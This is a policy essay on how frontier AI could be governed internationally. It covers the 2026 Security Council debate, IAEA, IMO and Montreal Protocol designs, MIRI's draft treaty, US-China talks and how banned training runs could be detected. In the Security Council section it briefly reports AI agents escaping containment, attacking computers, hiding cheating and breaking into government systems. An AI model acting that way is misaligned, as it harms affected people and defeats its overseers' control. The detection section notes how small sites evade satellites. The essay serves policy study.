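The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). France held the presidency in September 2026 and convened a meeting for the week when world leaders gather in New York. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The decision to hold a meeting is procedural, so no permanent member could have vetoed it.

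Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, told the Council about AI agents that had escaped containment, attacked other computers and changed their answers to hide cheating. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The companies clearly could slow down together. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others, though it might still be right to do so.

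Bengio named misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the main threats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a shared system of incident reports and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow* quotes him as arguing that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support.

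Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, put more weight on the unequal distribution of AI. He favoured open-source tools and wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents do. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that his company defended itself during the July break-in with a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. Stricter safeguards can therefore hamper defenders too, and any common standard would have to account for this.

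The speakers' proposals would need very different powers.

| Proposal | Supporters on September 23 | What the UN could do |
|---|---|---|
| A common system for reporting AI incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei | The Assembly could recommend one, but compulsory reports need a treaty or a Council order |
| Common standards for testing models | Altman, Amodei, Britain | UN bodies could help write them, with the same limit |
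| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | Existing rules already cover most of this |
| Ways to verify what models can do | Amodei | Inspectors would need the host state's consent or a Council order |
| Compulsory sharing of agents' activity records | Delangue | National laws could require it now, while a worldwide duty needs a treaty or a Council order |

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is the easiest to agree on and would probably change the least. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already promise never to develop such weapons, and Security Council resolution 1540 requires all states to forbid private actors to do so, whatever tools they use. A new agreement would have more effect if it required AI companies to test for such misuse. The convention has no inspection system, and an agreement on AI could lack one too.

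### Where the permanent members stood

None of this is likely to become a Council order soon, because the United States opposes international control of AI. On September 22, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews. He said American legislators would make rules for Americans and other countries should do the same for their own people. He added that governments cannot govern a technology they don't understand, and that the Council should focus on sharing good practice.

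National rules are a sensible way to address harm within one country, but they can't always prevent harm that starts in another. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister told reporters in New York about the OpenAI agent that had entered a government website. Australian legislators can regulate how Australians use AI, but such rules would not have prevented a test in the United States from going wrong.

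France and Britain wanted common rules. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the early atomic age and said the international community "must now regulate" it. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. Barrot wanted states to make the rules within the UN, while Miliband promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a group of large economies in which no country has a formal veto and most UN members have no seat.

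China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and asked for a stronger voice for developing countries. He criticised exclusive technological "small circles" and said every country should be free to choose its AI products, according to Xinhua. That position suits China, which sells AI abroad and is the main target of American chip controls. The position is compatible with common safety rules, but Fu's call for better regulatory frameworks and emergency responses did not commit China to limiting its own developers.

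尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls and talks between governments to proceed by consensus. At least two permanent members of the Council therefore opposed central control. The meeting produced neither an agreement nor a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

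### The debate of November 24

Latvia, which held the presidency in November, organised a debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. The debate was more about war and peacekeeping than the development of frontier models, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres used it to argue for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight and said AI companies must be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are.

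Guterres can propose such a framework but has no vote in the Council or the Assembly. He also repeated his call for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Global Issues reports that about 100 countries had tried and failed to start negotiations on one in Geneva the week before. The talks fall under a weapons convention whose members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a majority even without a Security Council veto.

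In a speech to the Security Council, India's ambassador accepted that terrorists might misuse AI, but also warned against denying states access to technology and against growing inequality between them, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Six days before the speech, a new informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time. The group may help members without AI companies understand what they are voting on, but it cannot make decisions for the Council.

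### Is the UN the right place?

The strongest argument for the UN is that almost every country is a member. A frontier model can harm people in any country, and most countries have no developer they could regulate. The G20 would exclude most of these countries, and an agreement between the United States and China would exclude all of them. Guterres pointed out that most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures.

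Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a handful of companies and their host governments control whether AI development slows down. She thinks the UN can ensure that the rest of the world isn't "simply the track that the AI race is run on". Giving other countries a say is partly a matter of fairness, but it could also make rules easier to enforce. Malaysia has more reason to inspect its data centres under a rule it helped write than under one written in Washington. If a haven refuses to comply, its neighbours can more easily justify sanctions that an international body has approved.

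The UN represents the world's people unevenly. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Countries with only about a tenth of the world's population could in principle form a two-thirds majority. The Security Council is even less representative. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* criticises the Council's permanent membership, which still reflects the balance of power in 1945, and UN procedures that date from the era of telegrams.

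The recent record supports the view that the UN can do little more than convene meetings. Shortly before the September meeting, Amodei called for slower AI development and the heads of several other companies backed him, but Oweke thought this was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. A larger role for the UN would require support from the United States and its allies, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". He also criticises AI companies for demanding international action while largely staying away from the UN's discussions. In July, however, people from several of them, including Anthropic and Google, became founding members of a commission run by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology.

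Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the UN should take on only what countries can't do well alone, such as monitoring AI incidents. If a model attacks computers in thirty countries, each may see only a small part of the attack, and a shared system could connect their reports. The Assembly could recommend such a system without asking the Council for an order. The system would work as long as developers and governments reported honestly, and Australia's experience suggests that an affected country often can't tell when they haven't.

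More ambitious rules would have to overcome a disagreement about what AI governance is for. Bengio wants to contain a danger, whereas India and China object to being denied technology. Many poorer countries also see too little access to AI as their main problem. An Assembly majority might therefore support restrictions on frontier development only if its members also received benefits such as computing power, training for their officials or access to useful models.

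## Could a new agency or a US-Chinese agreement do more?

Governments can set up a separate agency and choose its voting rules, as they have done for nuclear materials, shipping and the ozone layer. This would let them bypass the Security Council, where any of five states can veto an order. But no state has to join such an agency, and the United States and China are least likely to accept the rules that would best restrain them. A direct agreement between the two would avoid that problem but leave out every other country.

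### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The IAEA, which began work in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

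Most of the IAEA's inspections follow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty lets the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and each must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares all its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and lets inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. In return it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that opens more sites and records to inspectors, but states can decline it.

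Inspectors report a suspected breach to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states. The outgoing Board picks 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all the agency's members elects the other 22. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto.

If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it tells the state to correct the breach and reports it to the Security Council. The Board can also stop the agency's technical help and ask for equipment back. It can't impose sanctions, so any harsher penalty depends on the Council or individual governments.

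The five recognised nuclear powers have only voluntary agreements, under which they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency built the same way would send inspectors to Malaysia and Abu Dhabi but let the United States and China decide which of their data centres to open. That arrangement would be poorly suited to a danger that will probably appear first in the two leading countries, although it is defensible for a treaty meant to stop weapons from spreading.

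### Where enforcement ended in North Korea and Iran

The IAEA caught North Korea early, in 1992, when its inspectors took samples that didn't match the amount of plutonium the country had declared. The agency asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 1993 the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

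A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared that it had left the treaty, which members can leave with only three months' notice. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's first report, and the Council then imposed its first sanctions for a nuclear test.

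Iran stayed in the treaty. The Board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report the matter to the Council, which imposed sanctions that December. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

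On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not veto it, as they could have in the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and American aircraft hit three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. That autumn, inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

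The agency found evidence of a breach in both countries, and its Board voted to act on it. The difficulties came afterwards, when governments had to choose between waiting, bargaining and using force. An AI agency would have less time, because a training run on the scale of those in 2025 may take six months or less.

### Voting without a single veto

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, found a way to update its rules without waiting for every parliament. Between 1966 and 1973 governments adopted six sets of amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea, but none took effect because two thirds of the members had to accept each set formally and too few did.

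The 1974 version of the treaty reversed the procedure. Once two thirds of the members voting have adopted a technical amendment, it takes effect on a fixed date unless it is blocked by objections from more than a third of the members, or from members whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. If too few object, the amendment binds every member except those that objected. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments used this method to agree on new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002 and bring them into force in July 2004.

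The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, goes further. A two-thirds vote of its members, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, can tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The new limit binds every member, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state ratifies.

This distinction would suit a limit on training compute, which governments would have to keep lowering as algorithms improved. They could ratify the treaty once and vote on the limit every year.

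Weighted votes are another way to avoid both a veto for five states and equal votes for Tuvalu and India, but the choice of weights can let one or a few states block decisions. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's share of the votes roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 percent, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone. The IMO's tonnage test gives a similar advantage to the states that register the most ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, so they need few allies to stop a safety rule.

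If an AI agency weighted votes by computing power, the United States, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, could by itself pass any rule that needed two thirds. A double majority, which requires most states as well as most of the weight, would prevent that, but the United States could still block every rule. The agency could therefore cap the weight of any one state. With a cap of 20, the United States would count as 20 instead of 72, China as 10 and all other states together as 18, which would give them about 42, 21 and 37 percent of the vote. Neither the United States nor China could then block a simple majority alone, but together they could.

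The European Union uses a simpler safeguard. Most of its laws need the support of 55 percent of the member states, with 65 percent of the population. At least four governments must oppose a law to block it on population grounds, so the three largest can't block one by themselves.

A voting rule can also settle what happens when members can't agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand an inspection of another member's territory at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, which suggests that governments fear retaliation or embarrassment even when the rules favour them.

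Powerful states can also sway a vote without a veto, by putting pressure on other governments. In October 2025, IMO members met to adopt a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States had no veto, but it threatened tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees against governments that supported the charge. The members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone their decision for a year.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

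An international agency would need a very large staff to supervise every AI developer. In their 2023 paper *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues propose that it supervise governments instead. Their system would work roughly as follows:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum standards for civilian AI and founds an International AI Organization.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
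3. The organization audits each country to see whether its laws are adequate and its regulator applies them.
4. It certifies the countries that pass.
5. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

The organization can make these trade rules a condition of certification, so any member that keeps trading with a haven risks becoming an outsider itself. A haven could still invite a reckless developer, but the developer would have trouble selling its products or replacing its chips.

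Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and other governments can keep out airlines from countries with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. It listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country tightened its supervision.

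That record is encouraging about small and middle-sized states that depend on foreign business, but less so about large ones. In 2016 the same task force found that American rules on identifying companies' owners fell well short of its standard, yet it never listed the United States. An AI organization would also be tempted to go easy on the United States, its most important member, because the other members need American chips.

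Certification also doesn't cover the cases most like the break-in at Hugging Face. Import bans don't deter a developer that sells nothing, and a government's military projects fall outside the scheme. National regulators would have to find dangerous internal work themselves, and the organization would assess only whether they appeared competent to do so.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until developers could proceed safely.

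The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times the 10²⁴ limit. Smaller runs of at least 10²² FLOP would remain legal under supervision, and people could keep using today's models.

Members would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. That threshold is reasonable given the training limit, because 16 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would take about three to six years to perform 10²⁴ operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Members would also monitor the production and sale of new chips.

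A limit on computing power alone would fail as algorithms improved, so the draft treaty also forbids research that makes AI training more efficient or helps developers avoid detection. This is the most intrusive part of the treaty, because a regulator can count chips, but to stop an idea from spreading it has to watch researchers and restrict what they publish.

The enforcement clauses are much tougher than the IAEA's. Members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If credible evidence showed that someone was about to build a superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. This clause also applies to states outside the treaty. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and help the others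 confirm that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. This would stop a member from leaving the treaty and then building what it bans, as North Korea did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A treaty can't create all of these rights. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, and it takes priority over other treaties. A state that never signed the agreement could reasonably object that a training run isn't an armed attack. The threat of force also wouldn't be credible against the United States or China, since nobody can safely bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, so the treaty would hold between them only while both wanted it to.

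MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Whether the draft is reasonable depends mostly on how likely and how sudden the disaster it is meant to prevent would be. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal will accept a risk of war to prevent it, while someone who expects failures on the scale of the Medicare breach will consider the clause on military force far more dangerous than the AI.

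| Design | Who decides | Rule for decisions | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board of 35 states | Simple majority for most decisions | Report to the Security Council; loss of technical help |
| IMO safety rules | Treaty members | Two thirds, then silence counts as consent | The flag state must act; ports can detain the ship |
| Montreal Protocol limits | Treaty members | Two thirds, with majorities of developing and other countries | Help, a warning, or loss of treaty privileges |
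| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | An international organization that audits governments | Its founders would have to choose one | Loss of certification and trade |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Members may act on credible evidence | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| US-Chinese agreement | Two governments | Both must agree | Retaliation, or the end of the agreement |

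### One agency or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared older international regimes in their 2020 paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Their arguments for a single body are that it would have more political authority than a collection of small ones, could prevent contradictory rules and would be cheaper to take part in. A poor country can send a competent delegation to one agency much more easily than to ten.

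One argument against a central body is that large bodies are slow and hard to reform. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 percent. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that many accept.

When there are several bodies, governments can take a proposal to whichever one suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues warn that a state can use it to escape a strict rule, but note that a group of states can also use it to get round a forum where someone is blocking progress. They conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of problems could be worthwhile, but a badly designed one that governments could no longer change might be worse than having several.

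The tasks involved in governing frontier AI differ enough to justify separate groups of member countries. A system for reporting incidents improves with every country that joins and requires little of them. A limit on training runs needs only the few states that control the chips and the largest data centres, but those states have to accept close inspection. If governments put both tasks in one agency, disputes over the limit could hold up the incident reports.

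### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Call

Many governments without a frontier developer would like an international institution for AI. On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) urges companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also urges governments to share reports of serious incidents and calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

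The United States, China, France, Britain, India and Japan did not sign at the launch. The signatories still have some influence over AI development. The Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that TSMC needs to make advanced chips, the United Arab Emirates is hosting OpenAI's new data centre, and Singapore is a centre for Asian technology companies. Australia's prime minister also signed. OpenAI's model had entered the country's Medicare agency in June.

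The call doesn't commit anyone to creating the institution, and it doesn't mention votes or penalties. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when journalists asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and funding for Yoshua Bengio's research (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

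Seven weeks later France brought companies into a similar effort. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on November 9 with about 50 participants, many of them on video, which produced the Paris Call. Reports disagree about who signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives a list from the Canadian prime minister's office with six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The official text in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states and nine companies:

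- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The Canadian list adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was still open to new signatories, so the lists may differ because the governments published them at different times. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

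The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That last promise covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act mostly doesn't regulate. The governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all sides agree to share warnings about serious incidents.

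However, companies promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a haven could set an easy one. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could supervise models in different ways. It also notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions.

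CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to its contents, but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The criticism is fair, because the declaration sets no common limit on risk, so an outsider would struggle even to show that someone had broken it. Its most useful outcome may be the shared collection of test results, which needs no enforcement to help a country that can't test models itself.

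### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, have been holding their own talks. An earlier dialogue on AI met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng agreed to start a regular dialogue, with an "incident line" for warnings about AI accidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or attacks by private groups, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

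Trump and Xi Jinping approved the plan at the White House later that week. They named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

In November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest step, but if Chinese and American officials used similar tests, each side could better understand the other's warnings.

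The incident line has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. If an escaped Chinese model attacked an American power company, American officials might take it for an act of war, and a quick message from Beijing could prevent a disastrous response. But a government can send such a message only if it knows about the escape. OpenAI took weeks to notice some of its own incidents, and Australia heard about its breach almost three months after it happened.

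A hotline also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. As of mid-November, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

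Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations and, by China's account, to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough, and the White House had not yet published its own account. The leaders did not announce common tests or a definition of an incident, and left such details to the dialogue. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round for November 27.

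Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, so he seems to object less to rules than to an outside body making them.

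Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain "always" under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. He has not publicly offered to limit Chinese developers. China objects most firmly to American controls on technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, who expects a proposed American law against sales of chipmaking equipment to be "a pretty big red line".

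The chip dispute escalated in the week of the summit. On November 16 the United States announced that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need export licences unless the buyers were American companies. The rule was meant to stop Chinese developers from renting such chips abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance had done. China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had become less likely, partly because divisions in Washington left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

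### Should two countries decide for everyone?

Two governments can agree more easily than 193, and the United States and China could apply a limit to almost every frontier training run today through their own developers and cloud providers. Such a limit would also weaken each country's excuse for hurrying, which is that the other won't stop.

A bilateral agreement can become a global one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The other delegations obtained some changes, and nearly every country has since joined the treaty. An open negotiation from the start would probably have taken much longer.

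But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that devised it. India refused to sign because the treaty let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else, and later built its own. If Washington and Beijing allowed only the training runs they licensed, other countries would see this as an attempt to protect American and Chinese companies from competition. A French or Indian developer might be unable to catch up even if its work was safer than theirs.

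The two governments could also agree on rules that are too weak. Both want their companies to succeed, and people in other countries who bear part of the risk would have no vote. In the ten-state example of hosting a developer, two hosts that bargained only with each other would count 12 of the 60 units of damage from each developer and ignore the other 48. Those 12 units would be just enough to make both refuse if the gain from hosting were 10, but both would continue if it were 15.

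Agreements between two states are also fragile. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based medium-range missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same missiles. An AI agreement could fail for either reason. It would also depend on who was in office. CNA reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that relations would stay free of trouble while the two of them were in power, but Trump's party had lost control of both chambers of Congress two weeks earlier.

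The United States and China could remedy some of these weaknesses by agreeing on a limit first, then letting other countries join, vote on later changes and share in the inspections. Countries that accepted the limit would get access to chips and to models that had passed the tests. The two founders would give up some control but gain members that had a reason to watch for violations on their own territory.

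### Could the agency itself become a danger?

An agency that could stop any AI project in the world would have enormous power. It would know where the most advanced computers were and what the leading developers were working on. If it developed superintelligence itself while forbidding others to, whoever controlled the agency might be able to control everyone else.

This objection predates the IAEA. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union refused because it expected America's allies to outvote it in the authority, and it tested its own bomb three years later.

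A powerful member can also take over an agency from inside. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and threatened to stop paying its share of the budget. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't return to the post.

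Doing nothing carries a similar risk. A few companies already control the most capable models, and Bengio told the Security Council that concentrated power was one of the main threats from AI. If one company or government got far ahead of the rest, no voting rule or outside court would restrain it. The objection therefore applies more strongly to an agency that builds AI itself than to one that only keeps others from building the most dangerous systems.

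Founders could limit the danger through the agency's design. They could forbid it to train models or own large computers, and have one body set the limits, another inspect and a court hear appeals, so that no director could both accuse and punish a developer. They could also allow inspectors to collect only what they need to confirm that a training run stays below the limit, and have the agency's mandate expire unless most members renewed it.

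None of this removes the difficulty completely, because the agency would still need someone to enforce its decisions. The IAEA has no troops, so it cannot coerce anyone by force, but it also could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. If an AI agency left enforcement to its members, each powerful state could refuse to help and effectively regain its veto. An agency that can expose violations but must persuade several governments to act will sometimes fail. That weakness is probably worth accepting, because people might have no way to correct an agency that could act alone against anyone.

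## Could a prohibited training run be detected?

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The lower the limit, the fewer chips a violation takes, and the harder it is for an agency to tell the site from an ordinary building.

### How many chips to look for

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. (Epoch AI's figure is twice as high because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic.) Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40 percent of this speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, one chip then performs

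10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The largest known runs of 2025 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require about 145,000 such chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site needs about 200 megawatts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an international AI agreement. Only four specify which training runs to ban, and their limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

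| Size of run | H100 chips for 100 days | Power | Where this figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 289,000 | 405 MW | Limit in two of the proposals |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW | Largest known runs of 2025 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Limit in one proposal |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | Limit in MIRI's draft treaty |

Newer chips shrink the site further. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so about 1,200 of them could complete the run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Power use would fall by less than the number of chips. At the efficiency of the new Malaysian data centre, about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the run would need a little over 2 megawatts. A developer willing to wait a year could complete the same run with 800 H100s.

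### Chip registers and sales records

Since almost every advanced AI chip comes from TSMC, an agency could give each new one a number at the factory and record every later owner, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 such methods by how close they are to use, and expects a chip register to need engineering work but no new science.

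Sales records already provide a rough substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 percent of the total in specific data centres. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could carry out almost seven runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

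A register that started today would miss these older chips and any chips that smugglers had already moved. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agency tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Any chips that stayed hidden would make up a shrinking share of the world's compute. These chips might still become more dangerous for a time, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

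### Satellite images and electricity records

A large data centre is easy to recognise from above mainly because of its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on small buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

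The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The result still gives a rough idea of which limits satellites can help enforce. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so a treaty with a lower limit would need other ways to find violations.

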